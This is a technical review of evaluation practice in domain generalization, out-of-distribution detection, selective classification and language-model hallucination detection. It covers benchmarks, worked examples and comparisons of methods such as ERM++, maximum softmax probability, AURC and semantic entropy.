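*ERM++* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2023) made weight averaging part of the baseline. It also used validation accuracy to decide how long to train, retrained on the training and validation images together, and started from better pretrained weights. ERM++ averaged 68.9% on the same five datasets. The best earlier result was 68.1%, from SWAD combined with MIRO, a method that keeps a network's features close to those it learned in pretraining.

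Other methods lost most of their benefit when added to the ERM++ baseline. DiWA, which averages the weights of many separately trained networks, had scored 3.8 points higher than ERM but added only 0.4 to ERM++. MIRO's gain fell from 1.7 points to 0.5. Some of this overlap is unsurprising, since ERM++ also averages weights.

ERM++ is less simple than its name suggests. Without weight averaging, its score falls to 65.9%. With the older pretrained weights that the competing methods used, it scores 67.6%, slightly below both DiWA and the combination of MIRO and SWAD. Its lead over them depends on better pretrained weights, though it needs much less tuning and computation than DiWA.

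### How much pretraining explains

The choice of pretrained network can matter more than the choice of method. With a vision transformer as the network, ERM++ scored 65.3% after pretraining on ImageNet. It scored 76.9% starting from CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned web images, and 78.6% starting from DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million unlabeled images.

Pretraining may already cover the supposedly unseen domain. Yu and colleagues compared training the whole network with training only its last layer, which leaves the pretrained features unchanged. Training only the last layer was better on Office-Home (67.9% against 65.5%) but much worse on the sketches in PACS (45.9% against 77.1%), which look very different from ImageNet photographs. A method could score well on photograph-like targets just by preserving the pretrained features.

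Web-scale pretraining makes the overlap larger. Teterwak and colleagues sampled 200 images per dataset and looked for copies in LAION-400M, a large public collection of web images. They found near-exact copies of 7.5% to 9% of the images sampled from Office-Home, PACS and DomainNet. Even without copies, the pretraining data may contain many images in the same style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, 2024) found at least 16 million drawings, paintings and similar images in a deduplicated version of LAION-400M. When they trained CLIP only on natural images, it did noticeably worse on drawings, paintings and the like. They conclude that much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to new styles came from having seen those styles.

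Two other papers reach similar conclusions about the benchmarks. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) reports that fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet makes it worse on datasets that differ more from ImageNet, and calls for harder tests. *Generalizing Vision-Language Models with Dedicated Prompt Guidance* (2025) finds that existing datasets have too few classes and images to test models like CLIP adequately, and introduces a new one drawn from ImageNet.

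Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, tested whether pretraining accounts for the gains of recent methods. Before fine-tuning CLIP, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space, they scored each DomainBed test image by how closely its vector matched that of its correct label. They then used the scores to split the images into well-aligned and poorly aligned groups. They left out images with extremely low scores, which were often mislabeled, and images with very high scores, which often contained the label as text.

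| Method | Well aligned | Poorly aligned | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 79.0% | 48.1% | 71.5% |
| ERM | 71.1% | 47.0% | 65.5% |
| CORAL | 70.6% | 45.8% | 65.0% |
| Weight averaging | 79.8% | 53.0% | 73.6% |
| MIRO with weight averaging | 84.1% | 57.2% | 77.7% |
| CLIPood (stays close to CLIP's weights and outputs) | 84.7% | 57.1% | 78.1% |
| Training that includes the target domain | 91.0% | 75.8% | 86.8% |

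Every method does much worse on the poorly aligned images, so pretraining largely determines which images a network gets right. Pretraining does not fully explain the differences between methods, because the best ones still beat ERM by about 10 points on those images. Weight averaging alone accounts for 6 of those points. CLIPood's small lead over the older combination of MIRO and weight averaging disappears on the poorly aligned images.

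The 10-point lead is measured against a weak baseline. Fine-tuning with ERM lowered CLIP's overall accuracy by 6 points. The researchers ran each method with the settings its original authors recommended instead of searching for good ones on this network. CLIPood scores 6.6 points higher than CLIP without fine-tuning over all images, and about three quarters of that gain comes from the wildlife photographs in Terra Incognita, where CLIP alone scores only 33.2%.

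## Detecting unfamiliar inputs with the maximum softmax probability

Domain generalization methods are meant to make a classifier work on unfamiliar data. A more modest aim is to detect that an input is unfamiliar, so that a person can check it or the system can decline to answer. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection, or open-set recognition if the unfamiliar inputs are images of classes missing from the training set. The simplest detector uses the classifier's confidence, and many later papers reported large gains over it.

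Vaze, Han and colleagues found in *Open-Set Recognition* (2021) that most of the specialised methods' gain over the simple detector on the standard open-set benchmarks came from the detector's poorly trained classifier. With better training, the simple detector came within two points of the best specialised method they retrained, and a variant that skips one step of the calculation matched that method. Some other detectors still do clearly better on ImageNet and on inputs very unlike the training images.

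### From class scores to a detector

A classifier computes one number for each class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits z₁, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, proposed the largest of these probabilities as a measure of how familiar an input is. This is the maximum softmax probability, or MSP:

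MSP(x) = max_i p_i

Suppose a classifier is trained to recognize cats, dogs and horses, and a photograph of a cat produces the logits 4, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 64.7, so the probabilities are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, and the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is 0.84. A photograph of a giraffe produces the logits 1, 1.5 and 2. The probabilities are 0.19, 0.31 and 0.51, and the MSP is 0.51. A detector with a threshold of 0.7 accepts the cat and flags the giraffe.

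Setting the threshold requires only familiar images. A common choice is the value that 95% of them score above. The false positive rate at that threshold is the share of unfamiliar images that also score above it, so lower is better. The AUROC figures below are in percent.

The MSP is a poor estimate of the chance that the answer is right. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the classifier assigned an average probability of 91% to the digit it predicted. But real digits usually scored higher, so the MSP still separated digits from noise with an AUROC of 90%. The AUROC was 95% for telling CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 85% for telling handwritten digits from printed letters. The lowest AUROC was 61%, for a program that labels parts of speech, trained on newspaper text and tested on weblogs.

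Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the MSP to detect familiar inputs that a model had misclassified. They offered it as a starting point and hoped other researchers would surpass it.

### Rival detectors

Some rivals change only the last step of the calculation. Others look inside the network or change how it trains.

- The **maximum logit** is the highest logit before the softmax.
- The **energy score** combines all the logits as log Σ_j exp(z_j). Some papers use the opposite sign.
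- **ODIN** divides the logits by a constant, the temperature, before applying the softmax. It also alters the image slightly beforehand, in the direction that raises the top probability. Familiar images usually respond more strongly to this change.
- The **Mahalanobis distance** compares the network's internal features for an input, h, with those of the training images. It is the smallest value of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c) over all classes c, where μ_c is the average feature vector of class c and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary together. A deviation counts for more in a direction in which the training features hardly vary.
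- **Outlier exposure** trains the classifier on additional images from outside its classes and teaches it to spread its probability evenly over the classes for them.

Maximum logit and energy can rank inputs differently from the MSP because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Suppose a blurred cat that could pass for a dog gives the logits 12, 10 and 3, and an unfamiliar object gives 3, 0 and 0. The MSP is 0.88 for the cat and 0.91 for the object, so it ranks the object as more familiar. The maximum logits are 12 and 3, and the energy scores are 12.1 and 3.1, so both rank the cat as more familiar. The cat's logits show strong evidence for two known classes and the object's show weak evidence for one, but the softmax discards this difference in strength.

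### Tuning on the unfamiliar test images

The MSP has no settings of its own, while ODIN has two, the temperature and the size of the change to the image. The obvious way to choose them is to try several values on a mixture of familiar and unfamiliar images. If the unfamiliar images come from the test dataset, this method has the same flaw as oracle selection in domain generalization.

Suppose one setting of a detector scores 95% on noise and 75% on unknown animals, and another scores 80% and 85%. A researcher who picks the better setting for each test reports an average of 90%, but neither setting averages more than 85% across both tests. The 90% cannot be achieved in deployment, because nobody knows in advance whether the next unfamiliar input will be noise or an animal. The MSP has no such setting to choose, so comparing it with the tuned detector favors the detector, whose score relies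 on information about the test. Outlier exposure can benefit in the same way if its training outliers resemble the test images.

Using different unfamiliar images for tuning and testing reduces the problem, but only detectors with settings benefit from the tuning images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) compared 21 detectors that they describe as needing no unfamiliar samples. Eight of the 21 had settings to search, with eight combinations for ODIN and 42 for a detector called GEN. Krumpl and colleagues chose among these settings using a separate validation set that included unfamiliar images. In this comparison, the MSP, the maximum logit, the energy score and the Mahalanobis distance had no settings to search.

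### Retraining the classifier

Open-set benchmarks split a dataset's classes into known and unknown ones. In a typical test, the network trains on six of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the detector has to flag images from the other four. In the hardest of the six standard tests, the network learns 20 classes from Tiny-ImageNet and the other 180 are unknown.

Papers on new methods usually took their MSP scores from the same 2018 study. Vaze and colleagues found that the study's public code trained every network for only 30 epochs. They retrained the same small network, adding standard improvements from image classification one after another. The table gives their results on Tiny-ImageNet. Accuracy covers only the known classes, and AUROC measures how well known classes are separated from unknown ones.

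| Training and scoring | Accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 100 epochs, MSP | 64.3% | 68.9% |
| Maximum logit instead of MSP | 64.3% | 69.6% |
| 200 epochs, gradually falling learning rate | 77.7% | 74.8% |
| Stronger data augmentation | 79.8% | 76.6% |
| 600 epochs, learning rate restarted twice | 82.5% | 78.2% |
| Learning-rate warm-up and label smoothing | 84.2% | 83.0% |
| Five networks combined | 85.3% | 84.0% |

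The published MSP score on this test was 57.7%. Training for 100 epochs instead of 30 added 11 points, almost half of the total improvement. Label smoothing helped a lot here, but results on the other five tests were best without it. Vaze and colleagues left the combination of five networks out of their comparison with other methods.

They chose the augmentation and label smoothing by accuracy on held-out images of known classes, so no unknown class influenced the tuning. They then gave the same improvements to the specialised methods and tuned these two settings again for the strongest one they could retrain, ARPL+CS. For each class, ARPL+CS learns a point that represents everything outside the class, and measures an image's distance from those points. It also generates confusing examples during training as stand-ins for unknown classes.

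The next table gives the AUROC before and after retraining. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four CIFAR-10 classes as known and 10 or 50 CIFAR-100 classes as unknown.

| Test | MSP, published | ARPL+CS, published | MSP, retrained | Maximum logit, retrained | ARPL+CS, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 97.8% | 99.7% | 98.6% | 99.3% | 99.2% |
| SVHN | 88.6% | 96.7% | 96.0% | 97.1% | 96.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7% | 91.0% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 93.9% |
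| CIFAR+10 | 81.6% | 97.1% | 95.6% | 97.9% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5% | 95.1% | 94.0% | 96.5% | 96.7% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 57.7% | 78.2% | 82.7% | 83.0% | 82.5% |
| Average | 79.0% | 93.0% | 92.8% | 94.6% | 94.5% |

ARPL+CS had a published lead of 14.0 points over the MSP. Retraining both reduces the lead to 1.7 points, so about 88% of the claimed gain came from training. Replacing the MSP with the maximum logit removes the rest. Even without that change, the retrained MSP almost reached the score originally published for ARPL+CS. Using the maximum logit adds no computation, since the classifier already produces the logits, whereas ARPL+CS took three times as long to train on Tiny-ImageNet.

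These averages cover five splits into known and unknown classes per test, each run with one random seed. That is enough to establish a 12-point change but not to rank methods that differ by a few tenths of a point.

One rival method, OpenHybrid, was not properly tested. It estimates how common an input's features are among the training images. Its published average is 93.4%, and its 95.0% on CIFAR-10 is higher than any score for that test in the table above. When Vaze and colleagues retrained it under their own conditions, it fell well short of its published results. They think this is because its original training was far longer and used much larger batches. The maximum logit still beats OpenHybrid's published score on four of the six tests.

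### Accuracy and detection

Across the standard tests, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC was 0.95. Vaze and colleagues trace this connection to the length of the network's feature vectors, which grows during training for images of known classes but stays shorter for difficult or unknown images. Longer feature vectors tend to produce higher logits, so the maximum logit preserves this difference, while the softmax removes much of it.

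Another weakness of the small tests is that a network trained only on aeroplanes, cars, ships and lorries might flag a porcupine because of its colours or texture rather than because it is a new kind of object. Vaze and colleagues therefore built harder tests from bird species, aircraft models and related ImageNet classes, and graded the unknown classes by their similarity to the known ones. The table compares the maximum logit with ARPL. In this comparison, ARPL is trained without the generated examples because they required too much computation.

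| Test | Maximum logit, easy / hard | ARPL, easy / hard |
|---|---|---|
| Birds | 88.3% / 79.3% | 83.5% / 75.5% |
| Aircraft | 90.7% / 82.3% | 87.0% / 77.7% |
| ImageNet | 78.7% / 72.8% | 79.3% / 74.0% |

The maximum logit does clearly better than the competing method on birds and aircraft, and slightly worse on ImageNet. So the result for detecting new classes also holds on larger images and a larger network, at least against this one method. Neither method is reliable on the hard ImageNet classes, where both put more than a quarter of random pairs in the wrong order.

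### Noise, distant images and outlier data

A detector may also have to catch inputs that are not new classes of object at all. For these, extra data and feature distances can have a clear advantage. Vaze and colleagues tested classifiers trained on CIFAR-100 against three kinds of unfamiliar image and compared the maximum logit with published scores for outlier exposure:

| Unfamiliar images | Maximum logit, their own network | Maximum logit, a stronger network | Outlier exposure |
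|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 73.5% | 78.9% | 95.7% |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 83.3% | 88.9% | 86.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | 77.7% | 83.2% | 75.7% |

The maximum logit was worse at detecting random noise than CIFAR-10 images, even though noise looks nothing like a photograph and CIFAR-10 shows everyday objects much like the training images. On noise, outlier exposure beat the maximum logit by 17 points, even when the maximum logit used the stronger network. On CIFAR-10, outlier exposure was 7.5 points behind the maximum logit with that network, but the comparison is uneven because outlier exposure did not use the stronger network. Switching to it raised the maximum logit's score by more than 5 points on every test, and a better classifier might have helped outlier exposure too.

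The same problem affects a broader comparison over six unfamiliar datasets. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the maximum logit averaged 95.1%, ahead of the Mahalanobis distance (93.3%), energy (91.9%), ODIN (91.1%) and the MSP (90.9%). But Vaze and colleagues measured only the maximum logit on a well-trained network and copied the other results from earlier papers. A better network would probably have raised the results for energy and the MSP too, so the comparison does not show that the maximum logit is the better score. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the Mahalanobis distance reached 84.1% and the maximum logit 80.8%. That lead is more convincing because the maximum logit was measured on the better-trained network.

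### Familiar images that the MSP rejects

Larger comparisons on ImageNet are less favourable to the MSP. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) provides common software and test conditions for nearly 40 detection methods on ImageNet. It also includes tests in which a detector has to accept known classes in unusual pictures while still rejecting unfamiliar classes.

Krumpl and colleagues used this software to run their 21 detectors on 56 networks. All the networks were ResNet-50s trained on the same ImageNet images, and they differed only in training method. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the detectors on each network, then averaged each detector's ranks across the networks. The MSP was among the weaker detectors. SCALE, which reshapes the network's internal activations before computing an energy score, had the best average rank, 5.15. GRAM, which compares statistics of the features in several layers with those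 of the training images, averaged 6.54.

Tuning on unfamiliar validation images may have helped SCALE, which had seven settings to choose from, but it cannot explain the result for GRAM because GRAM had no settings to tune.

Krumpl and colleagues also split the familiar test images into those the network classified correctly and those it misclassified, and measured how well the detectors separated each group from unfamiliar images. KNN, in the table, measures an image's distance to the nearest training images in feature space.

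| Detector | AUROC, correctly classified | AUROC, misclassified |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.7% | 67.7% |
| KNN | 89.1% | 84.0% |
| GRAM | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The MSP does as well as the other two on familiar images that the network classifies correctly. It does worse overall only because of familiar images that the network misclassifies, since the network's low confidence on them makes them look unfamiliar. This may not matter to a user who wants a warning of any likely error, but flagging these images is a mistake for a detector of unfamiliar inputs.

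For a single network, the AUROC over all familiar images is the average of the two columns, weighted by the share of images in each group:

AUROC = a · AUROC_correct + (1 − a) · AUROC_wrong

Here a is the network's accuracy. At the 76% accuracy of a conventionally trained ResNet-50, the formula gives about 85% for the MSP and 90% for GRAM. It also helps explain why better classifiers made the MSP a better detector. On Tiny-ImageNet, retraining raised accuracy by 20 points. If the gap between the two groups was also 23 points there, moving 20% of the images from the second group to the first would add 4.6 points of AUROC. That is about a third of the 13.8 points that the MSP gained between the 100-epoch run and the fully improved one. The rest must come from changes in the scores.

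### Training recipes and rankings

Higher accuracy does not always improve detection, however. Over the 56 networks, detection improved with accuracy up to about the level of the conventional ResNet-50 and then declined slightly. The networks below that level were mostly adversarially trained ones, which had given up accuracy for robustness. Above it, the average decline is weak (a rank correlation of −0.08), but some recipes did great damage. The table gives the AUROC averaged over all 21 detectors and eight unfamiliar datasets:

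| Training recipe | Accuracy | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 75.90% | 88.90% |
| AugMix (mixes several altered copies of one image) | 77.63% | 89.72% |
| Mixup | 77.55% | 84.13% |
| CutMix (pastes part of one image into another) | 78.62% | 79.65% |
| TorchVision 2 (combines mixup, CutMix, label smoothing and more) | 80.92% | 74.33% |

AugMix and mixup give almost the same accuracy, but detection is more than 5 points better with AugMix. TorchVision 2, the most accurate recipe in the study, has an average AUROC 14.6 points below that of ordinary training. Krumpl and colleagues found that mixup, CutMix and TorchVision 2 squeeze the network's features into a smaller range, so the logits of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

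This seems to contradict the correlation that Vaze and colleagues reported, but the two studies covered different ranges of training length and accuracy. The small open-set networks started from short training and low accuracy, where Krumpl and colleagues also see detection improve. On ImageNet, Vaze and colleagues compared many architectures, so larger networks may have produced part of the correlation. Krumpl and colleagues also cite a 2024 follow-up, which Vaze and Han wrote with a third author, that found a negative correlation in large-scale tests.

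The recipe also changes which detector performs best. One of the detectors, ReAct, caps unusually high activations inside the network before scoring an image. The table shows the share of unfamiliar wildlife photographs that each detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ImageNet images, so lower is better.

| Training recipe | Maximum logit | ReAct |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 30.6% | 16.8% |
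| Mixup | 57.7% | 40.5% |
| CutMix | 70.9% | 58.5% |
| TorchVision 2 | 77.5% | 88.6% |

ReAct nearly halves the number of missed images on the conventional network but makes detection worse on TorchVision 2, so the conclusion of a paper that tested only one of these networks would depend on which one it used. ReAct relies on a pattern of high activations that conventional training produces and the TorchVision 2 recipe removes. Krumpl and colleagues suspect that developers adapted many detectors to conventionally trained networks because they usually test on those networks. GRAM is more stable, losing only 1.7 points on average when the training recipe differs from the conventional one.

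Krumpl and colleagues divided up the variation in AUROC across all their experiments by factor. The kind of unfamiliar image accounted for 34%, with classes similar to the known ones the hardest to detect. The combination of recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, and the choice of detector alone for only 7%. A ranking from one network and a few test sets is therefore weak evidence of which detector will do best elsewhere. The study covers one architecture in depth, although four vision transformers were also no better at detection despite their higher accuracy.

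A fair test of a detector therefore has to include the classifier's training in the tuning budget, and the training recipe with the highest accuracy on familiar images is not always the best one for detection. Vaze and colleagues selected by accuracy, which worked on small datasets, but on ImageNet the same rule would have chosen TorchVision 2. For networks with such heavy regularization, Krumpl and colleagues recommend either detectors based on feature distances or statistics, such as KNN and GRAM, or a separate evaluation on the network that will be used.

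## Detecting a model's own errors from its confidence or answer length

The MSP's tendency to reject misclassified images is useful to anyone who mainly wants to avoid wrong answers. Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats and dogs. It may call a blurred picture of an ordinary dog a cat, and correctly call a husky a dog even though the training set had no huskies. A detector scores well on out-of-distribution detection if it accepts the blurred dog and rejects the husky, but scores well on error detection if it does the opposite. Xia and Bouganis (2022), in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data*, remark that researchers usually test out-of-distribution detectors in isolation, although the purpose of rejecting such data is to protect the quality of the predictions.

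For image classifiers, a 2022 reassessment found no newer method that beat softmax confidence across a realistic range of conditions, though several beat it in particular settings. In tests of detectors for language models' false answers, a faulty way of labelling answers as right or wrong inflated the scores of many detectors. The simplest detector, answer length, had its score inflated the most.

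### Selective prediction and AURC

In selective prediction, a model withholds every answer whose confidence score falls below a threshold. Coverage is the share of inputs that it does answer. Selective risk is the share of those answers that are wrong:

selective risk = wrong answers above the threshold / all answers above the threshold

The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose a classifier gives five answers, and the threshold drops past them one at a time:

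| Answer accepted next | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|
| Right, confidence 0.95 | 20% | 0/1 = 0 |
| Right, 0.90 | 40% | 0/2 = 0 |
| Wrong, 0.80 | 60% | 1/3 = 0.33 |
| Right, 0.60 | 80% | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| Wrong, 0.50 | 100% | 2/5 = 0.40 |

The AURC is the average of the last column, 0.197. It would be 0.13 if both wrong answers were at the bottom, and 0.40 on average, the same as the error rate, if the answers were in random order. A researcher can therefore lower the AURC by ranking the answers better or by training a classifier that makes fewer errors.

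### A common test for image classifiers

Four groups of researchers had worked on error detection separately, under the names misclassification detection, out-of-distribution detection, selective classification and uncertainty quantification. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, tested methods from all four on the same data and scored them all by AURC. Their six datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN, iWildCam (wildlife photographs), CAMELYON-17 (tissue images from several hospitals) and BREEDS (ImageNet photographs grouped into broad classes). Besides ordinary test images, they used three kinds of shift:

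- **Sub-class shift** brings new varieties of a known class, such as an unseen breed of dog or tissue from a new hospital.
- **Corruption** damages the images in 15 ways, each at five strengths.
- **New-class shift** adds classes that the network never learned, either similar to the known ones or from a completely different dataset.

They trained small convolutional networks and also used a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet. The softmax baseline came in two versions. One is the ordinary MSP. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the network 50 times with randomly chosen neurons switched off and averages the probabilities. Among the rivals were the maximum logit, the Mahalanobis distance and three methods that change training:

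- **ConfidNet** adds a part to the classifier that learns to predict the probability assigned to the correct class.
- **DeVries and Taylor's confidence branch** adds an output for confidence. During training, low confidence mixes the correct label into the prediction, which reduces the loss, but it also incurs a penalty. Low confidence therefore pays off only on images that the network would otherwise get wrong.
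- **Deep Gamblers** adds an "abstain" class and treats the probabilities as bets. The loss is −log(o · p_y + p_abstain), where p_y is the probability of the correct class and o is the payoff for betting on it. A bet on abstaining is simply returned.

The table gives AURC multiplied by 1,000 for the convolutional networks.

| Method | iWildCam | iWildCam, new cameras | CAMELYON | CAMELYON, new hospital | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, corrupted | CIFAR-100 with Tiny-ImageNet as new classes |
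|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 62.3 | 69.5 | 10.1 | 143 | 5.62 | 93.0 | 321 |
| Softmax with dropout | 52.6 | 65.9 | 6.93 | 151 | 5.23 | 81.4 | 318 |
| Maximum logit | 90.2 | 87.8 | 10.1 | 143 | 6.38 | 94.0 | 270 |
| ConfidNet | 143 | 144 | 5.04 | 132 | 5.32 | 88.8 | 285 |
| Confidence branch | 95.8 | 100 | 33.8 | 282 | 5.22 | 97.5 | 338 |
| Deep Gamblers, abstain score | 101 | 88.8 | 4.08 | 218 | 5.39 | 88.8 | 291 |
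| Deep Gamblers, softmax with dropout | 54.8 | 72.7 | 4.30 | 273 | 5.29 | 82.3 | 327 |

Jaeger and colleagues conclude that no method from the literature beats the softmax baseline across realistic sources of failure. They checked their implementations of the other methods against the original results and found no sign that faulty code explained the outcome.

Some newer methods beat softmax on some tests. On ordinary CAMELYON images, Deep Gamblers' abstain score had an AURC 41% below that of the better softmax version, but on images from a new hospital it did much worse than either softmax version, and ConfidNet did best. Detectors designed for unfamiliar inputs performed best on new classes from very different datasets. With the transformer, the Mahalanobis distance also beat softmax at rejecting CIFAR-10 images after training on CIFAR-100 (219 against 238), but on ordinary iWildCam images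 its AURC was more than twice that of softmax (188 against 86.1).

The conclusion also depends on taking the better of two baselines, softmax confidence with and without dropout. ConfidNet beats the ordinary softmax score on 10 of the 23 tests, ties on one and loses on 12, with very large losses on iWildCam. Dropout usually helped the convolutional networks, but with the transformer it raised the AURC on tissue from the new hospital from 62.5 to 304. The results therefore support softmax confidence as a default, since newer methods have not reliably improved on it, but neither version was best everywhere.

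### Better classifiers or better selection

On BREEDS, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, the best result for ordinary test images came from a network trained with the Deep Gamblers loss but scored by its softmax probabilities with dropout. The loss seems to have produced a better classifier, but the abstain class, the method's main feature, added nothing there. *Towards Better Selective Classification* likewise attributes the gains of recent selective methods to classifiers that generalise better, and reports better results from using the classifier's own scores to decide when to abstain.

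An earlier comparison mixes the effect of a more accurate network with the effect of a better selection method. *Self-Adaptive Training* (2020) reports an error of 1.93% at 90% coverage on CIFAR-10, against 2.89% for the softmax baseline. But its error was already lower at full coverage, where neither system rejects anything (6.05% against 6.79%). The baseline figures came from earlier papers, so they belonged to a different network. Applying the softmax score to the new network would have shown how much the selection method contributed.

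Low numerical precision had also weakened the baseline. When a very confident network's probabilities round to exactly 1, the detector can no longer rank those answers. For the transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that AURC improved from 3.48 with standard 32-bit numbers to 0.95 with 64-bit numbers, which they used in their main comparison. Earlier papers that computed the softmax in 32 bits for such a network may have considerably understated the baseline because of rounding alone.

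### How separate tests hid the result

Researchers studying misclassification and selective classification mostly used ordinary test images, while those studying out-of-distribution detection used only new classes, so each group tested only part of the problem. ConfidNet, the confidence branch and Deep Gamblers are technically similar, but nobody had compared all three.

The metrics also made comparison difficult. Misclassification researchers usually report the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones. Any method that changes the classifier also changes which answers are wrong, so each such method is tested on a different set of errors. Suppose a classifier makes 10 errors in 100 images and the detector has an AUROC of 80%. A change in training adds 10 errors, all with very low confidence. The AUROC rises to about 90%, although the system makes twice as many errors and is no better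 at catching the original ten.

ConfidNet's published advantage came from the AUROC metric. Jaeger and colleagues confirmed that it had a higher AUROC than softmax with dropout on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, but dropout also made the classifier more accurate. Softmax with dropout did better on AURC, which reflects both the classifier's accuracy and how well confidence separates its errors from its correct answers. It scored 5.23 against ConfidNet's 5.32 on CIFAR-10 and 67.0 against 72.7 on CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

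For new-class shifts, Jaeger and colleagues removed the images from known classes that the network misclassified before computing AURC. This helps softmax confidence, which the usual out-of-distribution test penalises for rejecting those images. Removing them is reasonable if the purpose is to prevent errors, because a detector should not be penalised for rejecting a wrong answer.

### The weight of a confident error

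Two years later, a group that included several of the same researchers showed that AURC gives too much weight to errors made with high confidence (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024, *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*). If the model's most confident answer is wrong, the selective risk is 100% at the lowest coverage, and that error continues to raise the risk at every later step.

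They propose dividing the number of accepted errors by all inputs instead of only the accepted ones. The average of this quantity over all coverages is the AUGRC (area under the generalised risk-coverage curve). Three orderings of five answers, again with two wrong, show the difference:

| Answers, most confident first | Right-wrong pairs in the correct order | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, right, right, right, wrong | 3 of 6 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
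| Right, wrong, right, wrong, right | 3 of 6 | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Right, wrong, wrong, right, right | 2 of 6 | 0.41 | 0.28 |

AURC prefers the ordering with only two correct pairs to one with three. AUGRC does not, because on a large test set it depends only on the accuracy a and the AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · a · (1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

Improving either quantity while holding the other fixed always lowers the AUGRC.

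Traub and colleagues found that, on CIFAR-10, the abstain score of Deep Gamblers had higher accuracy and a better ranking than an entropy score with dropout, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors out of 446, mostly on images that were ambiguous or mislabelled. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three of 13 methods on five of six datasets.

This makes the small differences in the CIFAR-10 column above unreliable. In a test set of 10,000 images, one error at the very top of the ranking adds about 0.98 to the AURC in the table's units, and one in the middle adds about 0.07. The scores for ordinary CIFAR-10 images range only from 5.22 to 6.38, so a single mislabelled image could change their order. It would take many such errors to produce gaps of tens of points, like those on iWildCam.

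### Semantic entropy

Language models can also give fluent but false answers, called hallucinations. Their probabilities are harder to use than a classifier's because they can express one answer in many ways. A model that divides its probability among ten wordings of the same fact looks uncertain, even if those wordings together have a high probability.

Farquhar and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with semantic entropy, which measures uncertainty about meaning. The version in *HalluScan* (2026) has three steps:

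1. Sample K answers to the same question.
2. Group answers that imply each other, as judged by a second language model.
3. Compute H = −Σ p_k log p_k, where p_k is the share of answers in group k.

Suppose a model answers ten times when asked for the capital of Australia. Seven answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, so the entropy H is 0.80. If all ten mean Canberra, H is 0 even if each is worded differently, whereas counting ten different wordings separately would give 2.30. The method can't catch an error that the model repeats every time, because ten answers of Sydney also give an entropy of 0.

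### Labels based on word overlap

To test a detector, researchers need to know which answers are wrong. Many used ROUGE-L, which measures how much of the word sequence an answer shares with a reference answer, and counted an answer as wrong if its score fell below a fixed threshold, often 0.3. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) gives examples of how this fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied with a correct 12-word sentence, while the reference was "1813". Only one word matches, so precision is 1/12 and recall is 1. The ROUGE-L score is their harmonic mean, 0.15, which is below 0.3, so the correct answer is counted as wrong. The incorrect answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" and is counted as right.

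If the reference is one word, an n-word answer that contains it once scores 2/(n + 1), which is below 0.3 when n is at least 6. A detector that flags long answers can therefore predict the label without any information about the facts.

Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, analysed how labelling errors affect comparisons between detectors. Random errors pull every detector's AUROC towards 50% without favouring any of them. Errors distort the ranking if they depend on something that also affects a detector's score, such as answer length. For example, some detectors use the probability of the whole answer as their score. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or parts of words), so it shrinks as the answer gets longer.

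*The Illusion of Progress* tested detectors on three question-answering datasets, using two small open models and two sets of labels. One set came from ROUGE-L and the other from GPT-4o-mini, which judged whether each answer meant the same as the reference. The table gives average AUROC for prompts without example answers. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability of the tokens, and Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal representations vary across several sampled answers.

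| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 79.0% | 64.3% | 90.8% | 64.4% |
| Average length of ten answers | 78.0% | 68.0% | 86.4% | 64.5% |
| Eigenscore | 76.3% | 68.6% | 81.7% | 65.6% |
| Semantic entropy | 75.1% | 76.0% | 78.2% | 71.2% |
| Perplexity | 71.5% | 72.5% | 73.7% | 57.0% |

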